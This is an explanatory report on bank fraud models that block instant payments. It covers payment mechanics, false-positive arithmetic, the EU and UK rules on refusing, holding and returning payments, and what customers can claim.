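# When a Bank's Fraud System Blocks an Instant Payment: What Regulators Expect and What Customers Are Owed

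## What happens when a bank's fraud system blocks an instant payment?

An instant payment is a transfer between bank accounts that reaches the recipient within seconds, at any hour, and is normally final. Examples include Brazil's Pix, India's Unified Payments Interface and the US Federal Reserve's FedNow. In Europe, banks exchange instant payments in euros under a common rulebook, SEPA Instant Credit Transfer. The scheme has operated since November 2017, according to *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer* by the European Payments Council, the industry body that writes the rulebook. Macovei's *A2A payments* notes that the euro scheme no longer sets a maximum payment and that both US instant systems raised their limits to $10 million per payment in 2025.

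Banks use transaction monitoring, the automated checking of payments for signs of fraud, to decide which payments to let through. The checks may be fixed rules, statistical models or both. No employee could review a payment in the time available, so software makes the first decision alone, and it sometimes blocks a genuine payment, which is called a false positive. Some firms that face this problem are not banks, so the general term is payment service provider (PSP), which covers any firm licensed to hold payment accounts or carry out payments. This report uses "bank" as shorthand where the difference does not matter.

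### The path of one payment

Suppose a homeowner in Lisbon uses her banking app to order an instant payment of €4,000 to a roofer in Lyon whom she has never paid before. Her bank is the sending bank, and the roofer's is the receiving bank.

Her bank first checks whether the name she typed matches the account number, a step called verification of payee. The European Payments Council's *Status Update on SCT Inst Scheme* (2024) explains that, where the law requires this check, banks must complete it before they process the order. If the name does not match, she sees a warning and can decide not to send the payment.

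The sending bank's monitoring system then gives the order a risk score. The order goes through if the score is low, but a high score can lead to another warning, a hold or a refusal. At this stage the money has not left her bank. If the bank goes ahead, it reserves the €4,000 on her account and sends a message to a clearing and settlement mechanism, the shared system that carries messages between banks and settles what they owe each other. If a rejection comes back, the bank cancels the order and releases the reserved amount, as described in Oracle's *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*, a manual for banking software.

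The shared system can also stop a payment. Most of its checks are technical, such as whether the signature is valid, the message number is new, and the payment has not timed out. But the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2025) also describe two fraud tools inside the network. With a negative list, a bank names accounts at other institutions that its customers may not pay, or may not receive money from. With activity thresholds, FedNow rejects payments from an account that has sent too many payments, or too much money in total, within a chosen period. Each tool has a time limit. If a check exceeds it, the payment proceeds without that check and may settle.

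The roofer's bank then runs its own checks. Under the euro rules, it must credit him or reject the payment within ten seconds of the order. A rejection carries a code, and the European Payments Council's *Guidance On Reason Codes For SCT Inst R-transactions* (2024) lists the permitted ones. One means that the account is blocked, perhaps on suspicion of misuse. Another means a possible match under money-laundering, embargo or terrorist-financing rules. A third gives no reason, for countries where data-protection law rules out a more exact code. The fraud code is only for recalls, which are requests to get money back afterwards, so the homeowner's bank should receive a different code even if a fraud model caused the rejection.

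If the receiving bank accepts, the payment settles. In FedNow, the payment becomes final when the service records the debit and the credit in the accounts that banks hold at the Federal Reserve. The receiving bank must then make the money available within a few seconds. The roofer's bank can still restrict his whole account after that, in which case he can see the €4,000 but not spend it.

### What "blocking" can mean

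People speak of a blocked payment when any of several things has happened, and the consequences differ a good deal.

| Intervention | What the bank does | Whom it affects | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Asks the payer to think again before the order goes out | The payer | Yes; the payer can carry on |
| Hold | Stops the payment, or money already received, while it investigates | Payer and recipient, who both wait | Yes, by release, though the delay remains |
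| Refusal | As sending bank, decides finally not to carry out the order | The payer keeps the money; the recipient goes unpaid | Only through a new order, which the same model may stop again |
| Return | As receiving bank, sends the money back instead of making it available | The recipient loses the credit; the payer must find another way to pay | Only through a new payment |
| Account restriction | Stops some or all payments into and out of an account | The account holder and everyone who pays or expects money from that person | Yes, but payments that failed in the meantime do not revive |

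A rejection before settlement has much the same effect on the two customers as a return, but no money moves between the banks.

When a payment is held, it can be final between the banks while the recipient still has nothing. On FedNow, besides accepting or rejecting a payment, a receiving bank can answer "accept without posting", which means that it takes the money but wants to investigate before crediting anyone. The payment then settles, and by midnight Eastern Time on the next business day the receiving bank must report that it has credited the recipient, blocked the funds or rejected the payment, or that it is still investigating. A bank that rejects at this point must send the money back as a separate payment. Since "pending" is an acceptable report, the bank doesn't have to finish investigating by the deadline, and the procedures list a receiving bank that never finalises the status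 among the possible exceptions.

Account restrictions have the widest effects. If a bank wrongly refuses a homeowner's payment to a roofer, only that payment fails. If the roofer's bank mistakes him for a criminal and freezes his account entirely, his other customers' payments bounce and he cannot pay his suppliers, even though the fraud model may have flagged only one transfer.

### Why speed and finality matter

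Older transfers took hours or days, which gave customers time to reconsider and clerks time to notice something odd. The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) points out that instantaneous transfers leave little chance to intervene in time or recover the money. It refers to a "golden hour" after a fraud, when there is still a fair chance of intercepting the money. Criminals use that hour to move the proceeds through mule accounts, which are used to receive stolen money and pass it on.

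Because an instant payment is final, the payer's bank can only ask for the money back. In the euro scheme, the sending bank starts a recall, and the receiving bank has 15 banking business days to reply. The European Payments Council's guidance on codes lists the reasons it may refuse: the account no longer holds enough money, the recipient claims a right to the money, the recipient does not answer, or the law forbids repayment. If the receiving bank agrees, it sends the money back as a new payment and may deduct a fee, according to the European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025). FedNow works on the same principle, and the receiving bank may agree to a return request, refuse it, or send back only part of the sum.

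Card payments are easier to reverse than instant payments. If the goods never arrive or the cardholder did not make the purchase, the customer can dispute the payment, and the card issuer can claim the money back from the merchant's side through a chargeback. The Reserve Bank of India notes that payment networks typically offer chargebacks for merchant payments, but that transfers between accounts have no comparable safeguard. Nearly all the protection for an instant payment therefore has to come before it goes through, in the few seconds the model takes to assess it.

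To a bank's fraud team, blocking a genuine payment looks much less serious than letting a fraudulent one through. The genuine payment can go out an hour later, while the fraudulent one is probably gone for good. That is a good reason for caution, but it understates the harm of a wrong block. A buyer who misses the completion date on a house because of a blocked payment is harmed even though the money stayed safe.

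### Unauthorised and authorised fraud

The consumer organisation Which? defines unauthorised fraud as money leaving an account without the customer's consent. For example, a criminal steals a password or card details and uses them to order a payment. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the customer orders the payment. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) describes this as someone being tricked into sending money to a fraudster posing as a genuine payee. The fraudster may pretend to be a seller, a romantic partner or an investment firm.

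The most common kind of fraud depends heavily on the payment method. Criminals issued the order themselves in most fraudulent card payments in Europe, while manipulation of the payer was the leading type for credit transfers in nearly every reporting country, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), which drew on a joint report by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank. Payment Expert (2025) reported from the same study that credit transfers, which include instant payments, accounted for €2.5 billion of the €4.2 billion lost to fraud in 2024, and that manipulation made up more than half of the credit-transfer losses. In the UK, unauthorised losses fell 5% in 2025 to £703.4 million while authorised push payment (APP) losses rose 19% to £576.4 million, according to industry data reported by Payment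 Expert (2026). The Reserve Bank of India calls account-takeover fraud "negligible" in its own market, where most fraud is now APP fraud.

Part of the explanation is that banks have become good at checking who is giving the order. The EBA (2025) found that strong customer authentication, the European requirement to prove one's identity in two independent ways, still works against the fraud it was designed for. It does little when a criminal tricks the customer into making the payment herself. An unfamiliar phone or location may expose a thief who has taken over an account, but a deceived customer uses her own phone, at home, and passes every identity check. The fraud model has to rely on the recipient, the amount and how far the payment departs from her habits. On those signals the Lisbon homeowner looks much like a victim, because she is sending a large sum to someone new. Asking her to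 confirm the payment is of limited help, because a victim may be just as sure as she is and may have the criminal on another line telling her what to answer.

Open Banking (2026), the UK body behind the standards for starting bank payments from other companies' apps, reports that newer scams increasingly blur the line between authorised and unauthorised fraud. FF News describes criminals who trick victims into revealing one-time passcodes, then use the codes to set up digital wallets and spend from them. The victims did not make these payments themselves, and the payments are counted as unauthorised in UK industry statistics. This classification affects the victim's chance of a refund. According to UK industry figures, customers are fully refunded in more than 98% of unauthorised cases, while the rules for APP victims vary by country.

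### From data to a score, and from a score to a decision

A fraud model reduces what the bank knows about a payment to a single number. Banks seldom publish the inputs to their models, but *Project Hertha* gives a good idea of them. The BIS Innovation Hub, the technology research arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, ran the project with the Bank of England. The team generated an artificial data set of 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions and planted 2,000 money-laundering schemes in it. The warning signs included round amounts, money that moves on quickly, new accounts, sudden changes in behaviour and heavy dealings with risky countries. Hertha looked for accounts used to launder money rather than payers who were being deceived, so its results do not carry over directly to APP fraud, although stolen money often passes through the same networks.

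The better models in Hertha were supervised, meaning they learned from past cases labelled as criminal or not. Models that only looked for unusual activity did far worse. Reliable labels are hard to get in practice, though. When a bank refuses a payment, nobody finds out for certain whether it was fraudulent, so the next version of the model may learn from the investigator's guess.

A sending bank also knows its own customer much better than it knows the recipient. The Reserve Bank of India is working on a platform that would partly address this by giving the sending bank a risk score for the recipient before each payment goes out. Hertha suggests that a wider view helps somewhat, since banks found 12% more illicit accounts when they could add signals from the whole payment system.

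The bank chooses a threshold, and the system acts on payments whose fraud score is above it. There can be several thresholds, such as one for a warning and a higher one for a hold, and the bank can change them without retraining the model. For a given model, a lower threshold raises recall, the share of all frauds that the system catches, but usually lowers precision, the share of its alerts that are actually fraud.

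### An illustrative example

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent. The system blocks 70% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate ones, so it stops 70 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments (0.001 × 999,900).

Precision = 70 / (70 + 1,000) ≈ 6.5%

A system that treats 99.9% of honest payments correctly is therefore wrong in more than nine alerts out of ten, even when it works as designed. Legitimate payments outnumber frauds by almost 10,000 to one, so the 0.1% of honest payments it stops outnumber the frauds it catches. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. The assumed fraud rate, 0.01% of payments, is if anything high. The Paypers reported that in the first half of 2023 the European rate by number of payments was 0.003% for credit transfers of all kinds and 0.015% for cards. At 0.003%, the same system would catch 21 frauds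 per million payments, still stop about 1,000 honest ones, and be right in only 2% of its alerts.

Moving the threshold changes both errors at once. The first and last rows below are equally invented.

| Threshold | Frauds stopped, of 100 | Frauds missed | Legitimate payments stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 60 | 200 | 16.7% |
| Middle | 70 | 30 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Low | 85 | 15 | 5,000 | 1.7% |

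Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 30 more frauds but adds 800 false positives, about 27 for each extra fraud caught. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches another 15 frauds but adds 4,000 false positives, about 267 for each. The system catches the most obvious frauds first, and catching more means flagging payments that look increasingly like ordinary ones. A better model can catch more fraud with fewer false positives, but changing the threshold on the same model cannot. An instant payment may also be checked by both the sending and receiving banks. If the receiving bank also flags 0.1% of honest payments, independently of the sending bank, the number of honest payments stopped rises to nearly 2,000.

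If a stop is certain to prevent the loss, stopping a payment is worthwhile when the probability of fraud, p, times the loss, L, exceeds the probability that the payment is genuine times the cost of a wrong stop, C. The break-even point is p = C / (C + L). If L is the homeowner's €4,000 and C is €40 for the phone calls and the delay, the break-even point is about 1%, so the bank should stop her payment even if it is 98% likely to be genuine. The result depends heavily on whose costs are counted. A bank that must refund victims bears L itself, while most of C, including the cost of the late roof, falls on customers and may never appear in the bank's accounts.

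## What may and must an EU bank do within ten seconds?

In December 2026, two EU laws govern the Lisbon homeowner's payment to her roofer. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015 sets general rules for electronic payments, and the Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 adds the ten-second limit. Neither is clear about what a bank should do when its monitoring system flags a customer's payment because it may be going to a fraudster. A new Payment Services Regulation would settle this. The EU institutions have agreed on its wording, but it is not yet law.

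### The rules in force

Article 79 of PSD2 forbids a bank to refuse a payment order that meets all the conditions in the customer's framework contract, unless other EU or national law bars the payment. The framework contract is the general agreement between bank and customer that comes with every payment account.

A bank that refuses a payment must notify the customer, give its reasons if possible, and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind the refusal. It must do so by the end of the next business day, which is also the deadline for an ordinary transfer to reach the receiving bank. If the contract allows it, the bank may charge a reasonable fee for a justified refusal. The duty to notify does not apply where another law forbids the notice. The most important such law is the tipping-off rule, which bans a bank from telling a customer that it has reported, or may report, a suspicion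 of money laundering.

The Instant Payments Regulation has applied to sending as well as receiving banks in the euro area since 9 October 2025. Banks in other member states must be able to receive instant payments in euros from January 2027 and send them from July 2027. The ten seconds start when the sending bank receives the order, at any hour of any day. If the receiving bank has not confirmed within that time that the recipient can use the money, the sending bank must restore the payer's account.

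Verification of payee takes place before the customer authorises the payment, so it uses none of the ten seconds. If she goes ahead despite a mismatch, she does so at her own risk. The Bank of Portugal's service for these checks handled 404 million payments in its first year, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

The regulation also removed one cause of delay. Banks used to check each transfer against EU sanctions lists, and false matches delayed payments involving innocent people with common names. Banks must now check their customers against those lists at least once a day, and may not repeat that check during an instant payment. The EU made no similar arrangement for suspected fraud.

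### Why banks could not be sure when to stop a payment

A bank with doubts about a transfer must either pay or refuse it within ten seconds, and current law gives it no clear ground for refusing.

Suppose the monitoring system gives the homeowner's order a high risk score. She has enough money, she has proved her identity, and the roofer's account exists. Article 79 of PSD2 does not mention payers who have been tricked. If her framework contract lets the bank refuse suspicious payments, her order arguably fails to meet the contract's conditions. But Article 79 is meant to limit refusals, and a clause that let the bank refuse any payment its software flagged would defeat that purpose.

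PSD2 also lets the bank block a payment instrument, such as a card or the login procedure of a banking app, when it suspects unauthorised or fraudulent use. This suits a stolen card much better than a deceived customer using her own app. Blocking the instrument also stops all her payments with it when only one is in doubt.

Money-laundering law doesn't fill the gap either. It requires banks to hold back from transactions they suspect involve the proceeds of crime, but the homeowner's €4,000 is honest savings and would become the proceeds of crime only once a fraudster received it. The receiving bank is better placed to invoke these rules, because the suspicion concerns its own customer.

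The Instant Payments Regulation is also unclear, because it requires the sending bank to check the conditions for processing a payment without specifying whether the absence of suspected fraud is one of them. The technical rules under PSD2 require every bank to run transaction monitoring that can detect fraudulent payments, but the law is vague about what a bank may do when it finds signs of fraud.

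### An agreed text that is not yet law

The European Commission proposed the Payment Services Regulation in June 2023. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal in November 2025. The detailed wording appeared in April 2026 in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament's economic committee approved the agreement in May by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

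The Council then adopted its formal first-reading position on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to 0. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, found the result in the Council's records while Parliament's website still listed the position as awaited. The Portugal Brief dates the adoption to 5 November, but the Italian news agency Radiocor reported it in *Ue* on the evening of 29 October. Parliament's committee backed the text again on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. If Parliament accepts the Council's version unchanged, the text needs only to be signed and published.

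Reports differ on when the new regulation will start to apply. The Portugal Brief says 21 months after it enters into force, or 27 months for the extended name check. Radiocor reported that the measures would apply in stages, between 18 and 21 months after publication. If the regulation is published and enters into force in January 2027, most of the rules will start to apply between July and October 2028. On The Portugal Brief's timetable, the extended name check will follow in April 2029. PSD2 remains the law on refusals until the new rules apply. Unlike PSD2, the new regulation will bind banks directly, without 27 national versions.

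The April text still has provisional numbers, such as Article 59a and paragraph -1a. EU lawyers usually renumber such provisions before publication, so some numbers may differ in the final regulation.

### When the sending bank must stop a payment

Article 65 of the April text keeps the old rule that a bank may not refuse an order that meets the conditions in the framework contract, unless EU or national law provides otherwise. As an exception, a sending bank that has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect that a payment is fraudulent must suspend it.

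These reasons can come from transaction monitoring or any other relevant information the bank has, but a failed name check alone does not justify a suspension. Under the actual wording of the rules, a mismatch between the name and the account number can only support other grounds for suspicion. Parliament's press release on the November 2025 deal suggested instead that a bank would have to refuse every payment with such a mismatch. The difference matters for a roofer who trades as "Lyon Toitures" but banks under his own name, because a legitimate payment to his trade name could fail the check.

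A bank also may not suspend a payment merely because it is unusual. This protects the homeowner, who has never before sent €4,000 to a stranger in France. A model that only measures how far a payment departs from a customer's habits therefore produces evidence that Article 65 treats as insufficient. A bank can better justify a suspension if its model has learned from confirmed frauds and can identify a known pattern, such as a new recipient whose account several victims have reported, combined with a call in progress on the customer's phone.

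Article 65 gives no figure for how strong the suspicion must be. At the middle threshold in the invented example, about one alert in fifteen was a real fraud. A customer could argue that a bank that is wrong fourteen times out of fifteen has no good reason to suspect her. The bank could reply that fraud is some 650 times as common among those alerts as among payments in general, and that suspicion does not require proof. Both arguments are reasonable, and courts or supervisors will have to choose between them. The bank's position is weaker for payments just above the threshold, where the chance of fraud is lower than the average for all alerts.

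When a bank suspends an ordinary transfer, it must tell the payer what it needs from her and give her enough information to understand the risk it has identified. It must make all reasonable efforts to reach her before the normal deadline for the transfer, which is the end of the next business day. If the bank has asked her for information, she must be able to reach it at any time. The bank then decides whether to carry out the order.

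If the bank refuses the payment, it must tell the payer that it has done so, give the specific reasons and, where applicable, explain how to get the decision corrected. The new wording is better for customers than PSD2, which requires reasons only "if possible" and a procedure only for correcting factual mistakes. The phrase "where applicable" is a weakness, since a bank might argue that it has no procedure to describe. As under PSD2, other laws, including the tipping-off rule, can override the duty to notify. The bank may not charge for refusing a payment on suspicion of fraud.

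The sending bank must also notify the receiving bank of the refusal and the reasons. This makes sense if the account belongs to a criminal, because the receiving bank can investigate. But if the suspicion is mistaken, the roofer's bank learns that another bank has linked its customer to fraud, and Article 65 doesn't require either bank to tell the roofer.

### What changes when the payment is instant

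For instant payments, the bank has no duty to contact the payer before it decides. It must judge the order on its monitoring results and any other relevant information available to it. If it refuses, it must give notice within ten seconds of receiving the order.

| | Ordinary transfer | Instant payment |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the payer before the decision | The bank must notify her and make all reasonable efforts to reach her | No duty |
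| Information behind the decision | Monitoring results, other relevant information and her answers | Monitoring results and other relevant information |
| Latest time for notice of refusal | End of the next business day | Ten seconds after the bank receives the order |
| Content of the notice | Specific reasons and any correction procedure, subject to other law | The same |
| Fee for refusing on suspicion of fraud | None | None |

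The homeowner has fewer procedural rights because she chose the faster payment. If she had ordered an ordinary transfer, the bank would have had to ask her about the roofer, and she could have sent it his estimate. With an instant payment, she can explain only after the bank has refused. Software will almost certainly have made that decision alone, which raises separate questions under data-protection law.

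The wording of Article 65 suggests that a bank cannot suspend an instant payment for an hour while an employee looks into it. The article lets a suspension override several other rules, including the next-day deadline for ordinary transfers, but it does not list the ten-second limit in the Instant Payments Regulation. The deadline for the refusal notice is consistent with this reading. A bank that needs longer than ten seconds must therefore refuse the order and invite the customer to submit a new one. In the EU, a false positive on an outgoing instant payment will usually lead to a refusal rather than a hold.

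The notice will be hard to write well. The bank has to prepare its explanations in advance and link each one to signals in the model. "Our security system declined this payment" is quick to send but hardly a specific reason. "Other customers have reported this account for fraud" gives the homeowner something she can act on, but it may be unfair to the roofer and could warn a criminal who has her on the phone.

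Article 65 does not require the bank to change anything before the customer places the order again. An ordinary transfer might serve her better for the second attempt, because the bank would have to hear her side before deciding.

### Delays before the ten seconds begin

A bank has more freedom to slow a customer down before she places an order. On-screen warnings and questions, like the name check, come before the ten-second limit starts. The April text adds two waiting periods that do not depend on suspicion of a particular payment.

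Article 51 requires banks to let customers set spending limits for each means of payment, either per transaction or over a period. The bank may not change a limit on its own initiative or carry out an order that exceeds it. When a customer raises her limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours. This delay hinders criminals who persuade victims to raise their limits and pay at once. The Instant Payments Regulation already gives customers a right to set limits on instant payments, but without the four-hour wait.

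The same delay applies when a customer remotely activates a banking app for an existing account, which guards against thieves who install the app on their own phones. Customers can shorten either waiting period or opt out of it, but the change cannot take effect until the current period ends.

If the homeowner has set a limit of €3,000, her €4,000 payment will fail even if the fraud model rates it as low risk. The bank must tell her why it failed and how to raise the limit. Unless she has changed the default delay, the higher limit will take effect after four hours, and she can then pay the roofer. She chose the limit and knows how long she must wait, unlike a customer whose order the fraud model refuses.

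Article 51 also gives banks a firmer right to block a card or app when they suspect fraudulent use, even if the contract has no clause allowing it. The bank must give specific reasons, before the block where possible and immediately afterwards at the latest, unless another law forbids it. Within two business days, it must reassess whether those reasons still hold. Under Article 53, the customer can ask for the block to be lifted at any time, and both the request and human support for it must be free, with support available at least during business hours. Article 65 provides no equivalent review or human support when a bank refuses a single instant payment, although a customer who loses all access needs them more.

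### What the receiving bank may return and must return

The roofer's bank makes its own decision under Article 69. If it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, it may return the money to the sending bank instead of making it available to the roofer. If those reasons are "clear and incontrovertible", it must do so. As with the sending bank, neither a failed name check nor an unusual payment is enough on its own.

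The same degree of suspicion thus requires the sending bank to act but only permits the receiving bank to do so. That is a little odd, since the receiving bank can see the suspect account, including its age and how quickly money leaves it. The drafters may have wanted to protect recipients, who have often already delivered the goods or done the work.

"Clear and incontrovertible" is a very demanding test, and a risk score alone can hardly meet it when most alerts are false. The obligation to return money will probably matter mainly where the bank has independent confirmation, such as a police notice about an account or its own finding that the account is a mule account. Most returns prompted by a model's score will be voluntary.

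The bank also has only seconds to decide whether to return an instant payment, because this power ends when the bank would otherwise have to make the money available. Once the roofer can spend the €4,000, his bank can no longer send it back under this provision and would have to rely on other powers, such as those in money-laundering law. From July 2027, the money-laundering powers will come from a directly applicable EU regulation adopted in 2024.

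When the receiving bank returns an instant payment, it must notify the sending bank within ten seconds of when the sending bank received the order. It must give its reasons as far as the tipping-off rule allows, and immediately send back any money it has received. The sending bank must then restore the payer's account to the state it would have been in without the payment. It must also tell the payer, free of charge, that the money has come back and that fraud-prevention measures stopped the payment, again subject to the tipping-off rule.

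These provisions protect the payer fairly well. The homeowner gets her €4,000 back within seconds and knows roughly what happened. Article 69 contains no matching duty to inform the recipient, though the suspicion may well concern him. The roofer may first hear of the return from his customer, who knows only that a bank suspected him of fraud.

### What banks may know and share

Articles 65 and 69 both depend on the transaction monitoring that Article 83 requires. The Commission's 2023 proposal for that article allowed banks to use only the data necessary for monitoring. A bank could use information about the customer and her typical behaviour, the history of the account, details of the payment and its recipient, and data about the online session, such as the device's IP address range. It could not keep the data longer than necessary, or after the customer had left the bank.

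The proposal also allowed banks to share information about suspect accounts under formal arrangements, once they had sufficient evidence. Fraud reports from two customers of the same bank counted as sufficient. A tradesman could easily meet that threshold without committing fraud, because two households angry about leaking roofs might sincerely call him a fraudster when their dispute is about bad work.

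Sharing a suspicion with other banks can harm a customer more than refusing a payment, because those banks may close the customer's account or reject an application. The Commission wanted to rule out such consequences. The less strict compromise bans a bank from making decisions about a customer relationship based solely on shared information it has not assessed itself. The roofer's bank could therefore not close his account just because his details had appeared on a shared list, but it could do so after its own assessment. His protection will depend largely on how thorough that assessment has to be.

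Under Article 59a, banks may exchange data with online hosting services and with telephone and internet companies when there are objectively justified grounds to suspect a user of fraudulent behaviour, but only as far as necessary to prevent or detect fraudulent payments. A link between a bank account and a fake online shop could give a bank a much better reason to stop a payment than the payment's size.

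### Does a wrongful refusal cost the bank as much as a missed fraud?

Missing a fraud is already expensive for a bank when the criminal makes the payment himself from a customer's account. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish bank customer who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a fake copy of her bank's website, collected her login details and took about €700. The bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. On 15 October 2026 the Court ruled that the bank still had to refund her immediately, by the end of the next business day at the latest. The bank could then try to recover the money from her, but would have to prove gross negligence. A bank may withhold the immediate refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer herself of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities.

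The new regulation would partly reverse this result. Under Article 56 of the April text, a bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence may withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates, if it tells the customer why in writing.

The cost of missed fraud will rise, because PSD2 gives no general right to a refund for authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

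| The bank's error | What the customer can claim under the April text |
|---|---|
| It lets a thief make a payment from her account | A refund, less up to €50 in some cases; nothing if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence |
| It lets a consumer pay a criminal who posed as that bank through the bank's own apparent channels | A full refund if she promptly tells the bank and the police, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence |
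| It has objectively justified reasons to suspect a payment but does not suspend it | Protection from all loss, unless she acted fraudulently |
| As receiving bank, it ignores clear and incontrovertible reasons | Protection from all loss, unless she acted fraudulently |
| It refuses a genuine payment | No fixed sum; she still has her money and must look to national law for any further loss |

If a sending bank ignores its own suspicions, the April text makes no exception for gross negligence by the customer. A careless victim of a fake investment firm could recover everything if her bank had good reason to suspect the payment but sent it anyway. The bank must prove that it did not breach Article 65.

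Customers can also bring claims under Article 83. Parliament said in a November 2025 press release that banks without adequate fraud-prevention mechanisms would have to cover customers' losses. Article 54 of the April text accordingly lists Article 83 among the grounds on which a customer can ask a bank to correct a payment. The customer must notify the bank without undue delay, and normally within 18 months of the debit.

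A customer whose genuine payment the bank refuses is in a much weaker position. The regulation makes banks liable for payments they fail to carry out or carry out late, but Article 65 treats a refused order as never received for the purposes of that liability. PSD2 has the same rule. This makes sense when the refusal is justified, since otherwise every fraud a bank stopped would count as a late payment. But the wording does not distinguish justified refusals from mistaken ones.

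Suppose the roofer charges the homeowner €300 because he kept a day free for her and her deposit never came. She can argue that the bank broke the ban on refusing orders that meet the contract. The rule on burden of proof should help her, because it covers any breach of Article 65, which arguably includes a refusal without good reason. To recover the €300, she would still have to find a right to damages in national contract law and prove her loss. The roofer's position is worse if his own bank returned the money. Under Article 69, the receiving bank bears the burden of proof only on whether it neglected its duty to return a payment, not on whether it should have let one through.

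The difference is large enough to affect where a bank sets its threshold. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the bank €10 in staff time, and a missed fraud costs it a €4,000 refund. By the break-even formula p = C / (C + L), the bank saves money by stopping any payment with more than about a 0.25% chance of being fraudulent (10 / 4,010). If the homeowner's €300 is included, stopping the payment is worthwhile only above about 7% (310 / 4,310). When the chance of fraud is between those two figures, refusing the payment benefits the bank but leaves the bank and its customers worse off overall.

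The bank's total savings also far exceed its total costs. With the middle threshold in the earlier example, the system stopped 70 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments. If each fraud would have cost the bank €4,000, it avoids €280,000 in refunds and spends €10,000 on wrongful refusals. Each wrongful refusal would have to cost the bank €280 for it to break even.

This calculation assumes that the bank would have had to refund every fraud, which the April text does not require. If a criminal poses as a relative or an investment adviser and the bank has no good reason for suspicion, the victim normally bears the loss. Liability under Article 65 depends on what the bank had reason to suspect, and the bank's monitoring records will often be the best evidence of that. If the bank let through a payment with a high score, it will have difficulty explaining why in court. For the bank's lawyers,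 the safest course is to refuse every such payment, but the rule that an unusual payment is not by itself suspicious weighs against this. Customers will benefit from that rule only if courts and supervisors examine refusals as closely as they examine missed frauds.

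## How long may a British bank hold a suspicious payment, and what does it owe the customer?

A British bank may hold an instant payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Britain's instant payment system, Faster Payments, normally delivers money in seconds, but it is not covered by the EU rule that banks must carry out or refuse an instant payment within ten seconds. The Payment Services Regulations 2017, the main British law on electronic payments, require only that the money reach the receiving bank by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, an amendment has let banks go past that deadline while they investigate a suspected fraud.

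### The duty to pay

In 2018 criminals persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move £700,000 to "safe accounts" in the United Arab Emirates. The couple visited a Barclays branch for each of the two payments. Both times the bank phoned Mrs Philipp before sending the money, and she confirmed the payment. She later sued, arguing that Barclays owed her a duty not to pay if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her.

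The UK Supreme Court, in *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), unanimously rejected that argument. If the account is in credit and the customer's instruction is clear, the bank must carry it out promptly, however unwise the payment. Mrs Philipp had relied on *Quincecare*, an older case about agents who give payment instructions for a customer. If a bank has reasonable grounds to believe that an agent is stealing from the customer, it must check that the customer authorised the payment before it pays, because customers do not authorise agents to defraud them. Barclays did not have to make that check because Mrs Philipp had given the instructions herself.

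Barclays won because it had paid, but the Court's reasoning also helps customers whose banks wrongly refuse to pay. Unless the contract expressly provides otherwise, a bank breaches its duty if it refuses or fails to carry out a clear instruction. The 2017 regulations also put PSD2's limits on refusals into British law. A British bank that wants to refuse payments on suspicion of fraud therefore needs contract terms that allow it.

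### The hold, step by step

*The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (HM Treasury, 2024) gave banks the power to hold a payment by amending regulation 86, which sets payment deadlines. The power covers sterling payments within the UK that the payer has authorised and the recipient did not initiate. It does not cover card payments or transfers abroad like Mrs Philipp's.

Suppose a homeowner in Leeds orders an instant payment of £4,000 to a roofer in York on a Friday morning, and her bank's monitoring system flags the order. The bank's business days are Monday to Friday.

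| Time | The bank's position |
|---|---|
| Friday morning | The bank receives the order, and the ordinary deadline starts to run |
| End of Monday | To continue the hold, the bank must by now have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the homeowner, and must have notified her |
| Tuesday to Thursday | The bank may keep the payment on hold while it contacts her or a relevant third party to decide whether to pay |
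| End of Thursday | The bank must have paid or refused |

If the bank has no reasonable grounds for suspicion by Monday evening, it cannot use the power to hold the payment, even if strong evidence of fraud arrives on Tuesday. It can still refuse the payment by Monday evening if the contract allows it.

The bank may use the extra days only to make enquiries, including with third parties such as the police or the roofer's bank. The delay must last no longer than necessary, so if the bank establishes on Tuesday morning that the roofer is genuine, it must pay then. It may not routinely wait until the fourth day.

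The regulation sets the limit in business days, so descriptions in hours can mislead customers. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) describes the extension as "up to a further 72 hours", and The Global Treasurer's *New Four-Day Freeze on Suspicious Payments Sparks Mortgage Concerns* (2024) gives the whole hold as 96 hours. The Leeds homeowner could wait from Friday until the following Thursday. An English bank that does not count weekends and bank holidays as business days could hold an order received on Christmas Eve 2026 until 4 January.

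Regulation 86 does not require a bank to have any suspicion to hold a payment for the first business day. A bank can stop a Faster Payment because of a model's alert and still meet the ordinary deadline. The Treasury wanted more time for complicated cases such as romance and investment scams, in which the victim trusts the criminal and may need more than one conversation to see through the deception, which the Treasury's memorandum calls breaking the fraudster's "spell".

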